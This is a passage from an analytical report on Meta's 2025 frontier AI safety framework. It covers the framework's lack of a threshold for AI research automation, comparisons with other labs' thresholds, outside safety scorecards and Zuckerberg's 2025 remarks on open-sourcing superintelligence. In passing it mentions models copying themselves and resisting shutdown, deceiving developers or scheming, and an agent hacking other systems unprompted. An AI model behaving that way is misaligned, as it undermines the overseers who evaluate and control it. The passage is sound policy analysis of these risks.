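This was a more reasonable position in February 2025 than it looks now. GPT-5, which came out six months later, had a time horizon of only a little over two hours, and most research projects take far longer. Even companies that worried about AI research automation were unsure how to test for it. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* described an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover advanced autonomous behaviour as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It also called the threats from autonomous behaviour novel and said methods for assessing them were still evolving.

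But Meta's models could not cause any of the six outcomes on its list either, so Meta had little reason to leave out a danger just because it had not arrived. Meta did not try to show that AI research automation was less likely or further off than an engineered pathogen, which it needed to do to justify the omission.

Meta also had options short of a full threshold. OpenAI kept a second list of "Research Categories" for capabilities that did not yet meet its criteria, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. It promised to work on threat models and tests for these and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a similar list for dangers that needed more investigation. Its only item was cyberattacks, for which Anthropic did not yet know where to set a threshold. Anthropic did have thresholds for AI research, while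 Meta had them for cyberattacks but not for AI research.

Meta's nearest equivalent was its promise to look for new outcomes, which it could have used to add AI research automation at any time. Meta did something similar 14 months later, when its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* added loss of control as a third area of risk.

### Releasing a model that can do research

Suppose that, while the 2025 framework is in force, Meta trains a model that can do a research engineer's job. It writes training code, works out why an experiment failed and runs the next one, for days at a time with little supervision. Meta's tests find no significant uplift towards any of the six outcomes, perhaps because the model knows little biology and is no better at hacking than models people can already download. Meta therefore rates it as moderate risk. The framework lists "Release" as the measure for moderate-risk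 models, which can mean publishing the weights.

Meta would not have to publish them. It assesses some risks outside the framework, and it might prefer to keep such a valuable model for itself. But anyone at Meta who wanted to stop the release because of the model's research ability could not point to a threshold that the model had crossed.

On 4 February 2025, a day after Meta's framework came out, Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 of its own, explaining why such a release could be dangerous. The company warned that if a model could fully automate AI research, anyone with unrestricted access and enough computing power might soon reach capabilities far beyond the other dangerous ones in the framework. It thought this could be catastrophic without an effective defence. Even a model that only sped up AI progress substantially could have "long-lasting consequences" if its weights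 leaked.

In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 22 September 2025, however, Google DeepMind expected acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows rather than from a model alone, so a thief who took only the weights would gain less. The same is true of someone who downloads them. This makes the release in the example less dangerous, though probably not by much if the downloader is a rival company that already has its own workflows and data centres.

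A fair objection to the example is that a model this good at programming would probably not get through Meta's cyber tests so easily. Meta wrote that it would typically test a model for cybersecurity risks once the model could code well enough. The abilities it would look for overlap with a research engineer's. They include finding and exploiting flaws in complex, real-world code, for one cyber outcome, and carrying out long tasks that require planning and tool use, for online fraud. A model that can repair a large training program and run experiments for days is likely to have at least some of these abilities. If it gave attackers significant uplift, Meta would rate it as high risk and withhold it.

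If the 2025 framework had stopped a model that was highly capable at AI research, it would probably have done so through its cyber tests. These tests are not very dependable for this purpose because they measure hacking, and a model can be good at AI research without being equally good at hacking. Meta's comparison with existing models makes the tests more likely to miss such a model, because it may add little to what attackers can already do even if it is far better at research than any other available model.

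Meta might also respond to a high rating by trying to remove the model's knowledge of hacking. If that worked, the cyber risk would fall to moderate, and Meta could release the model with its research ability intact. The single sentence on automated AI R&D matters here because anyone who downloaded the model could ask it to help restore the missing skills. A careful tester would therefore not accept that the risk had fallen, but a less careful one might, and Meta's rules were too vague to show which was right.

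### Internal use

AI research automation could also do harm without any release, through the developer's own use of the model. The 2025 framework's appendix counts "closed deployment", meaning use inside the company or in its products, as a kind of release. For models it did not plan to release externally, Meta would test how well the safeguards withstood attempts to bypass them, and would take into account that fewer people had access and that it had protected the model from theft.

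At the high threshold, Meta would limit access to a core research team. This keeps criminals out but does little about AI research automation, because the users who matter most there are the company's own researchers, and that team would use the model to build its successor. Meta could run thousands of copies in its own data centres without changing the model's rating. At the critical threshold, Meta would stop development, but only a cyber, chemical or biological threat scenario could lead to a critical rating.

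Meta also said little about what a model might do on its own while working inside the company. It wanted its tests to account for abilities such as deception, which could make the results unreliable, but it set no rules for supervising a model that was writing the code for the next one.

Other companies were also slow to deal with internal use. In February 2025, Google DeepMind required a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk was low enough) only before making a dangerous model generally available. In September it extended this to large-scale internal use of models that had reached its thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's framework covered "significant agents deployed only internally" if they were a substantial advance on earlier systems. Amazon, by contrast, ruled out only the public deployment of a dangerous model without safeguards, so its staff could have used one to automate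 research.

### What other developers had in 2025

When Meta published its framework, the three companies with the longest-standing frameworks already covered AI research automation. Anthropic had added a threshold for it in October 2024, and OpenAI's older framework included it under "model autonomy", as METR recorded in March 2025. Google DeepMind had two thresholds for it in the version published a day after Meta's framework. Amazon and Microsoft also set thresholds in February 2025. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) put AI research under "advanced autonomy".

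| Developer | Date | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | AI progress becomes substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate. | The model fully automates AI research and development at a competitive cost. |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | The model does general tasks worth several days of human work, or nearly all coding tasks at expert level. | The model fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour. |
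| Amazon | February 2025 | None | The model replaces human researchers and fully automates the development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks. |
| Anthropic | 31 March 2025, kept on 14 May | The model fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. | The model dramatically accelerates the growth of effective computing power. |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career research engineer. | The model fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. |
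| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. | The model fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. |

Anthropic defined its higher threshold with some arithmetic. Effective computing power combines the amount of hardware used in training with improvements in how well developers use it. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power behind the leading models grew 4.2 times a year. Better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements after training a factor of 3:

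4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

A model would cross the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected two years of this growth in a single year, which is 35², or roughly 1,000 times. Anthropic admitted that the last factor was an informal estimate. The number is still useful because outsiders can check and dispute it, which they could not do with Meta's "significant uplift".

Anthropic also had a simpler way to rule a model out, which was to assume that it was below both thresholds for AI research if it could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Google DeepMind planned to look at its own research as well as test results. It reasoned that outsiders were unlikely to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it did, so its own progress would be good evidence of what a model could do. Meta could have used this method too, and avoided some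 of the difficulty of simulating a threat scenario. However, a company using this method sees the acceleration only after it has begun.

The consequences of crossing a threshold varied. At its lower threshold, Anthropic had to protect the weights strongly against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. At its higher threshold, it also had to protect them against states. OpenAI required strong security at its lower threshold. At its higher one, it would halt further development until it had worked out which safeguards were needed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked these out.

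The hypothetical research engineer would probably have reached OpenAI's lower threshold and Microsoft's, and perhaps Anthropic's. At OpenAI or Anthropic, the model would very likely have stayed closed, because a company that has promised to protect a model's weights from theft can hardly publish them. Amazon's threshold required full automation, so a model that still left some of the research to people would fall below it, and Amazon could have released that model just as Meta could.

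Even the stricter companies allowed themselves exceptions. Google DeepMind could accept weaker security if it judged that the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to lower their safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without such safeguards. OpenAI's conditions for doing this included disclosing it publicly and staying more protective than the other developer. These rules have since changed, and Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version in February 2026.

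Of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 survey, six had a threshold for AI research automation. These came from the five companies in the table and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. The other six, from Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, the Emirati company G42 and the South Korean company Naver, did not. G42's list of dangers was almost the same as Meta's and included biological threats and cyberattacks. Cohere concentrated on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

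xAI and Naver did at least include loss of control, though this did not always amount to much. One of xAI's conditions for deploying a model was that it should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. That is a very low bar, and it measures a model's honesty rather than its ability to speed up AI research. Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA listed neither loss of control nor AI research automation among the dangers they covered.

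## How outside assessors judged the 2025 framework

The most detailed outside assessment ranked the 2025 framework fourth of twelve, just ahead of Google DeepMind's. Two broader assessments of the companies put Meta far behind Google DeepMind. The assessors measured different things, and most paid little attention to AI research automation.

### Grading the written commitments

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored each framework against 65 criteria they based on practice in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it never mentioned, 25% on one it partly addressed, and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. Phrases like "we may consider" earned less than firm promises. The researchers took a weighted average of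 the scores in each of four areas and then averaged the four results.

| Area | Meta | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification: finding risks and working out how they could cause harm | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation: setting limits and ways to measure against them | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
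| Risk governance: who decides and who checks | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 21% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

All twelve companies scored low. The researchers thought this might be natural in such a young field, but they also calculated that a company could have scored 54% just by copying the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

Meta did best where it had worked backwards from outcomes. It got the highest mark of the twelve for risk modelling, 41%, because it published a threat scenario for each outcome and explained how it had developed the scenarios. It also got the highest mark for describing the harms it wanted to prevent. SaferAI's researchers called its promise to stop developing a critical model, and its process for deciding when to do so, "highly commendable", but gave the promise only 50%. This was partly because the promise applied only to a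 model that "uniquely" enabled an attack, and partly because Meta had no plan for withdrawing a model after release. The researchers attributed the lack of a plan to Meta's practice of releasing models openly.

Governance was Meta's weakest area. The company got 75% for explaining how it would decide whether to release a model, but 0% for each of internal audit, board oversight and protecting employees who raise concerns. It got 10% for security against theft, compared with 74% for Amazon, which had described its protections in nearly three pages.

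The researchers acknowledge that their scores measure only whether a company had made a commitment, not whether it was a good one. A company could score well for having a clear threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model.

Small differences in score don't mean much. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, and the paper is not entirely consistent about Meta. It lists more clearly quantified thresholds among Meta's strengths, but its detailed scoring gives Meta 0% for quantitative thresholds.

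SaferAI had also helped G42, one of the companies it graded, write its framework. G42 came third with 24%, three points above Meta. The researchers disclosed this help several times. It did not affect Meta's own score, but it may have affected the ranking even if they graded scrupulously, because people who advise on a framework tend to recommend what they look for when grading one.

Meta had improved a great deal since SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024, when Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta, according to the news site Semafor. Meta had no framework then, so publishing one was bound to help. But SaferAI had also switched from counting research papers and the documents that companies publish with their models to counting only the frameworks. This probably helped Meta, which had a fairly detailed framework and had published very little about its tests of Llama 4.

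### How much the missing risks counted

SaferAI's researchers listed AI research automation among the risks Meta had left out, along with loss of control, persuasion, and nuclear and radiological weapons. They gave Meta 25% for its coverage of known risks and 10% for justifying its exclusions. The 10% was for Meta's four criteria, which give some indication of why a risk might be excluded, but the researchers wanted Meta to say which criterion each excluded risk had failed. They found the omission of AI research automation especially notable because OpenAI had used very similar criteria and included it.

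However, these marks had little effect on the total. Coverage and justification each make up half of a category that is worth 40% of risk identification, which is itself a quarter of the overall score:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05

Each was therefore worth 5% of the total. If Meta had covered every major risk and got full marks for both, its overall score would have risen from 21% to about 30%, still below OpenAI's 33%. Adding AI research automation alone would have raised the score much less. Amazon had a threshold for AI research automation and got the same 25% for coverage as Meta, which had no such threshold.

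Meta even earned some credit for its one sentence on automated AI R&D. One criterion covers whether a company's tests allow for improvements people make to a model after training. The researchers gave Meta 25% for recognising that a model might help with such improvements, and called this "nuance" commendable. Meta deserved the mark, but it was for better testing of the dangers already on its list.

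Readers therefore learn very little from the 21% about how well Meta had prepared for AI research automation. The comments beside the individual scores are more useful.

### Why the rankings disagree

AI Lab Watch (2025), Stein-Perlman's website, gave Meta 5% in July 2025. Anthropic came first with 27%, and Google DeepMind got 21%, or 20% in the version that SaferAI cited. Meta scored between 0% and 2% in six of the site's seven categories. It got 28% in the seventh, help for safety research, which carried 14% of the weight and so supplied almost four of Meta's five points.

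AI Lab Watch gave the most weight to risk assessment, which covers testing models for dangerous capabilities, and scored Meta 1% in that category. It graded companies on what they had done, not on plans such as the long description Meta had just published of how it would test its models, and it had little evidence to grade for Llama 4.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers much more than companies' frameworks. It grades companies on six subjects, including the tests they have run, the harm their products already do, their research on extreme risks and how much they disclose. A panel of outside experts sets the grades. For the summer 2025 edition, six experts assessed seven companies (Future of Life Institute, 2025). By 2026 there were seven experts and nine companies.

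Meta got an F both overall and for safety frameworks in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which came out before the 2025 framework existed, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Meta a D overall and a D+ for its framework. The full report, *AI Safety Index* (2025), counted the framework as a meaningful step forward that might lead to better disclosure. Meta still got an F for existential safety, which covers preparations for AI at least as capable as people, and a D- for sharing information.

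The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), raised Meta to a D+ overall and a C- for safety frameworks. The panel used evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. By then Meta had replaced the 2025 framework with the 2026 one, so the C- is not a grade for the 2025 text.

| Assessment | What it graded | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Published frameworks | 21% | 20% |
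| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Safety practices | 5% | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | All six subjects | D (1.10) | C (2.08) |
| Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks only | D+ | C+ |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | All six subjects | D+ (1.32) | C (2.01) |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks only | C- | C |

SaferAI says the rankings differ because it graded explicit commitments in the frameworks, while the other two assessors also considered things like research and model cards. Meta had made more specific commitments than Google DeepMind on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, but Google DeepMind did better in other areas. Both rankings can therefore be right, and a company can rise in SaferAI's by making more explicit commitments, without doing any more testing.

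This explains most but not all of the gap. The Future of Life Institute's panel also graded the frameworks separately, and again put Google DeepMind ahead. For at least the 2026 edition, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but the panel's experts did the grading. They had no fixed weights, so they could give some parts of a framework more weight than others. SaferAI had marked Google DeepMind down for hedged wording. An expert might reasonably have forgiven the wording because Google DeepMind had thresholds for AI research and Meta did not. Outsiders can't check whether this happened, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

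Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, but it would have come fourth in 2026 even with its old score of 1.10 because other companies fell. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that xAI dropped from fourth to seventh over the same period. Z.ai also slipped. Despite Meta's better grade, the Future of Life Institute listed it among four companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous limit.

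Two of the institute's indicators reflect its campaigning. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Both are among the ten indicators for information sharing, so they can't account for much of Meta's overall grade.

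AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute both gave AI research automation little attention when assessing Meta. AI Lab Watch had no separate category for it, though it gave 21% of the weight to preventing scheming, in which a model deceives its developers while pursuing its own goals. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute criticised xAI for having no data on AI research abilities and praised Anthropic's tests of them, but its main recommendations to Meta were about whistleblowers, measurable thresholds and audits. Meta had added AI research automation to its framework by then, so the institute had less reason to raise it.

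### Misuse by people and AI acting on its own

The Center for AI Policy criticized the framework's scope directly, which is hard to do with scores. It objected that Meta had considered only misuse, even though experts expected AI agents to be a major trend of 2025.

An AI agent given an ordinary job by a company might break into another company's computers because that is the quickest way to finish, even though nobody has misused the model. Meta's cyber tests might still have caught this, but they measured how much a model would help an attacker and were not designed to find out whether it would break in unprompted. The framework also had no threshold for a model that did.

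The objection is good, but it only partly covers AI research automation, which the group did not mention. Meta engineers who use a model to build its successor are using it as intended, and the model may do exactly what they ask while oversight falls behind. A threshold for agents that act beyond their instructions would not cover this case.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed the framework the week it came out, alongside Google DeepMind's new version. He complained that Meta's framework contained nothing on AI research automation or persuasion, which other companies' frameworks had covered. He thought Meta had left them out because it was looking for a direct route to a specific catastrophe.

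Mowshowitz also picked out the sentence on automated AI R&D. He took it to mean that a future Llama able to automate research would not worry Meta unless the improved model then helped with something like a cyberattack. His reading fits the text. SaferAI's researchers gave Meta credit for the same sentence because they were assessing whether Meta's tests were realistic, while Mowshowitz was asking which dangers Meta cared about.

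Mowshowitz preferred how Google DeepMind handled models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. DeepMind treated such models as a problem to prepare for, without first working out which disaster would follow. Meta's insistence on a causal path to disaster is easier to defend for biology, where the path from a model to a weapon is fairly clear, than for a gradual loss of oversight. That loss may already be under way at the company by the time anyone can describe in detail how it happens.

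His other complaints were mostly about how much freedom Meta had left itself. The framework had no section on governance and no set procedure for loosening its own rules. He particularly feared that Meta would cite a danger in a rival's closed model to justify an open release. He admitted that he was giving Meta no benefit of the doubt, and the review reads that way. But SaferAI found the same weakness in governance in a much drier assessment.

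### A welcome for the concession

The framework's critics also praised parts of it. The Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's acknowledgement that some models may be too dangerous to release, calling it "a refreshing concession" after the company's long publicity campaign for open-source AI. Mowshowitz thought any published policy was better than none, because people could now argue about it. He was pleasantly surprised that Meta planned to test models with their intended release in mind, and considered its cyber scenarios a good-faith effort.

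The Center for AI Policy pointed out, though, that the concession was not entirely voluntary, because Meta had already made a promise in Seoul. The group also noted that nothing in the United States required Meta to follow its own framework, and called for binding, independent safety evaluations.

California has since passed a law, SB 53, that allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. SaferAI's researchers say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A violation would be especially hard to prove against a framework that relied on expert judgement as heavily as Meta's did.

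## What Zuckerberg said in 2025 about open-sourcing superintelligence

On 30 July 2025, almost six months after Meta published the 2025 framework, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would require the company to be careful about what it open-sourced. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Several reporters took the statement as a retreat from open release, which he had championed since 2023. He had made an exception for very capable models all along but had never said which models it covered.

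### Openness and its exception

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for open release in "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", the letter he published alongside Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. In passages that Engadget reprinted in *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he argued that open-source AI would be "safer than the alternatives". He thought that as long as everyone had similar models, governments and institutions with a lot of computing power could keep bad actors with less of it in check. He also dismissed the worry that Meta was giving away a technical lead. He said AI was so competitive that open-sourcing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" over the next best ones.

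This safety argument assumes that the danger comes from a bad actor with limited resources. It does not help much with loss of control, which could begin at a well-meaning company that has more computing power than anyone else.

Zuckerberg had already allowed for an exception to open release in June 2023, on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*, he said that Meta would need to reconsider open release if AI reached superintelligence, but that until then it was the best way to get feedback on safety. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that "the stage we are in right now" favoured openness.

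Zuckerberg went into more detail on 18 April 2024, in *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3*. He told Patel, a podcast host, that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta made. He said Meta would not open-source a model if there was "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and the company felt that doing so was not responsible.

Patel asked what such a change might look like. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract, and said the question was which behaviours Meta could not mitigate. Patel pointed out that people could remove mitigations from an open model by fine-tuning it. Zuckerberg agreed this was an issue, but he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having much stronger AI than everyone else. When Patel asked about biological weapons, which defenders may not keep up with, Zuckerberg suggested leaving some knowledge out of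 a model's training, but conceded that a sufficiently bad actor could still be a risk.

Patel also wished that Meta had a written framework, as other companies did, specifying which findings would rule out open release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, though he thought violence and fraud needed more attention at the time. A month later, Meta promised in Seoul to write such a framework. The 2025 framework barred the release of high-risk models, which made Zuckerberg's exception more definite for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not for AI research automation.

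In the same interview he gave a second condition for open release, unrelated to safety. Patel asked whether Meta would open-source a completely safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He explained that Meta usually open-sourced its infrastructure but not its products, such as the code for Instagram. If a model became "more of the product itself", he said, open-sourcing it would be a trickier economic decision.

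### Llama 4 and the Behemoth discussions

Zuckerberg spoke to Patel again on 29 April 2025, three weeks after the release of Llama 4, in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. Patel said other AI companies believed that whoever fully automates software engineering and AI research could run millions of copies of the system and repeat years of progress in weeks or months. Zuckerberg found this "pretty compelling" and said it was why Meta had a big coding effort. Meta was building a coding agent and an AI research agent specifically to advance Llama, and he expected AI to write most of the code for this work within 12 to 18 months.

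A year earlier he had told Patel that a runaway improvement in AI was not particularly likely. He still expected physical limits to slow AI's improvement, because data centres take time to build and need permits and power. He also gave the example of Meta's advertising staff, who already had more good ideas than they could test because they were short of computing power and each experiment needed hundreds of thousands or millions of users. An AI that produced more ideas would be useful only if they were better than the ones Meta was already testing.

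This is a serious argument against a sudden jump, but advertising experiments are unusually slow. Many experiments on language models need computing power but no users. In any event, Zuckerberg was describing a deliberate attempt to automate AI research, less than three months after Meta had published a framework with no threshold for such automation.

The largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, was still unreleased. It had more than 2 trillion weights, and Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta was trying to work out how an average developer could use something so big. On 30 June he reorganised the company's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI. Fortune (2025) obtained the internal memo, in which Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight".

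On 14 July, The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Wang and a few other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. The technology writer M.G. Siegler noted that the decision was not final and that people inside Meta seemed to be debating it. According to *Meta May Rethink Open Source AI Strategy Amid Behemoth Delays*, Meta had delayed the model after underwhelming internal results. Meta responded that its position on open source was "unchanged", but did not say whether it would release Behemoth. Notebookcheck later reported that Meta had abandoned the model after disappointing tests.

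### The letter of 30 July

Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence* on Meta's website on 30 July 2025. Most of the letter is about giving everyone an AI that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals, probably through smart glasses. He contrasted this with the goal of unnamed companies that wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people to live on a "dole" of its output.

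The letter opens by describing AI research automation, though Zuckerberg did not use the term. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. Nine paragraphs later, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be rigorous about mitigating the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". In the next sentence he returned to empowering people, and he did not mention safety again.

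Zuckerberg presented self-improvement as a sign that superintelligence was close, and did not say what the safety concerns were. The risk of publishing a model that can improve itself would be a good reason to be careful, but he did not give that reason.

He also did not name a test or threshold, or say who would decide. He did not mention the 2025 framework, whose rule for high-risk models was much stricter than a promise to be careful. For dangers outside the framework, Meta could publish a model or keep it private and say in either case that it had been careful.

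The letter also leaves open when this caution would begin. On a call with investors later that day, Zuckerberg defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in every way. A model that could do all of Meta's AI research but was worse than people at other things would not meet that definition, so a developer that waited for superintelligence before restricting its releases would probably have already published a model that could do AI research well. Zuckerberg may well have meant to start earlier, since he spoke on the call of concerns that arise "as you approach" superintelligence, but he did not say how much earlier.

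What Zuckerberg wanted to share also changed, though less obviously. In 2024 he argued that open source would keep power out of the hands of a few companies. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) places that passage beside his new letter. In 2025 he wanted to share "the benefits of superintelligence" as broadly as possible, and he stressed Meta's ability to deliver technology to billions of people through its products. Meta can share benefits this way without publishing any weights.

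### The earnings call

That afternoon, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked whether Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought greater returns on its infrastructure. Zuckerberg replied that it had not "particularly changed", according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said Meta had always open-sourced some models and kept others closed, and that he expected it to keep doing both and to remain a leader in open source.

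He then described two trends. The first was that some models were becoming too big for most other people to use in practice, and Meta had to ask whether sharing them was helpful or was "primarily helping competitors". The second was the "whole different set of safety concerns" he had written about in his letter that morning. He had not mentioned competitors there, so people who read only the letter would have thought safety was his only reason for holding models back.

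Zuckerberg also gave investors an example of AI systems improving Meta's own technology. Teams had adapted Llama 4 to build autonomous agents that helped improve the algorithm that chooses what people see on Facebook. He called this profound but said that it was happening in low volume. It is very different from a model designing its successor, because a better Facebook feed does not make Llama better at research. If this was what he meant in the letter by AI systems "improving themselves", the phrase overstated what they had done.

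His plans were more ambitious than the example. He called self-improvement "a very important area of research", because an AI cannot become smarter than people by learning only from them. He also said that the most aggressive predictions about how fast AI would progress had so far been the most accurate. In April 2024 he had expected society to have time to get used to AI, so the exception he described then may have seemed much closer by the summer of 2025.

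### How people read the letter

Most of the press noticed the one sentence on open source. Nolan, writing in Fortune the next day, thought Meta might be preparing to scale back its open-source approach. Engadget thought Zuckerberg was laying the groundwork for a much less open superintelligence and had played down the change on the call. Siegler commented, "Bye bye open source." Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) suggested that Meta might now talk less about open source as a tool for individual empowerment.

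Some coverage went further than Zuckerberg's letter. SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta's vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) reasonably described a pullback from open release, but also stated as fact that Zuckerberg would keep superintelligence proprietary, which he had not said. Nolan listed AI becoming "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society" among the risks behind Zuckerberg's caution, but in the letter that phrase appears in a later paragraph about what the rest of the decade would decide and has no stated connection with open release.

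Jackson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is 'Now in Sight'*, instead criticized Zuckerberg for writing so little about safety and so much about progress, which she took as a sign of self-interest. His motives are hard to check, but she was right that he wrote much less about safety than about progress.

Nolan had asked Meta for comment outside normal working hours and did not receive an immediate reply. Meta's public position was the one it had given two weeks earlier about Behemoth, which Zuckerberg had effectively repeated to investors. That position is consistent with almost any release policy, because a company that has always released some models and kept others can release far fewer and still say its position has not changed.

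### Why Meta might have wanted to close its models

Reporters and analysts gave several explanations for the apparent shift. Zuckerberg had linked the decision on open source only to safety, model size and competition.

| Explanation | What Zuckerberg said | What others reported or suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Superintelligence raises new concerns, which he did not name. | Jackson found his treatment of safety very brief. |
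| Competition | Sharing the largest models might mainly help competitors. | Jackson thought releasing Llama had backfired financially because DeepSeek built on it. |
| Cost | Meta's infrastructure was a "massive bet". | Anmuth asked whether the search for returns had changed his thinking on open source. |
| Llama 4's weak results | Public rankings were easy to game. | Meta reportedly delayed Behemoth because of poor internal results. |

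The safety explanation is somewhat credible because Zuckerberg had expressed the same reservation twice before, when he had no obvious plan to keep any model closed. But it fits Behemoth poorly, because people inside Meta reportedly found that model disappointing, and such a model is not an obvious candidate for being too dangerous to release. Zuckerberg could have been worried about the safety of future models and still have had a commercial reason to close the next one.

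Zuckerberg's point about size also depends on competition. He had told Patel in April that the whole value of a model like Behemoth lay in distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. He estimated that a distilled model could keep 90 or 95% of the intelligence at a tenth of the size. Most developers could not run Behemoth, but they could use smaller models that others had distilled from it. The outsiders best able to run Behemoth were large companies, many of them Meta's competitors. If Meta was worried about developers who could not use such a big model, it could release distilled versions, and releasing the original as well would not harm them.

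The evidence that rivals had gained from Llama is weaker than Jackson suggests. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published some smaller models built on Llama, but it developed R1, the model that made it famous, from its own base model. Zuckerberg's remark to investors is better evidence that Meta was worried about competitors. In his 2024 letter, he wrote that releasing a model gave away no massive advantage, but a year later he wondered whether releasing one would mostly benefit the competition.

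His views may have changed because Meta's plans had changed. The personal superintelligence in his letter is a consumer product, and the quality of the model would be a large part of its appeal. He had told Patel in 2024 that open release would become a harder economic choice in that situation. But Meta still earned nearly all its money from advertising. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that she did not expect generative AI to bring in meaningful revenue in 2025 or 2026, so Meta would have been protecting future income.

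High spending is a weaker reason for keeping model weights private than it seems. Meta planned capital expenditure of $66–72 billion in 2025, about $30 billion more than the year before, and Zuckerberg said he looked for ways to turn that money into better products. But publishing the weights does not make training more expensive, and it costs Meta money only if keeping them private would have earned more. High spending can also be a reason to publish them. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that if outsiders found ways to run Meta's models 10% more cheaply, the company could save billions of dollars.

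Llama 4's reception is a good explanation for why Meta abandoned Behemoth. Patel pointed out in April that Maverick ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model's answer is better. Zuckerberg replied that his team could easily have tuned a version to rank near the top, but that Meta cared more about how people used its products. In August, an analyst in Fortune (2025) still said that the Llama models had "seemingly stalled".

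But weak models do not explain a preference for closed ones. A company that is behind has little to lose by giving its models away, and may win over developers who would otherwise use a rival's. Sceptics had already explained Meta's openness this way, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), saying that Meta had come late to AI and was trying to open up the field. On that view, Meta would lose interest in open release once it expected to catch up. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was working on models that would "push the frontier in the next year or so", and he had just hired an expensive team to build them. The expectation of catching up explains the timing of the letter better than Llama 4's failure does, although this remains an inference about his motives.

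### Reversal or restatement

On safety, the July 2025 letter restated Zuckerberg's earlier position in vaguer terms. In April 2024 he had said that Meta would not open-source a model if it felt that doing so was irresponsible. In the letter he promised only that Meta would be careful about what it open-sourced. He now expected Meta to face that decision sooner, because he thought superintelligence was in sight.

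The change in Zuckerberg's position was about competition. He had always made open release conditional on its benefiting Meta, and in the 2024 letter he argued that it did. On the earnings call he was no longer sure, at least for the largest models.

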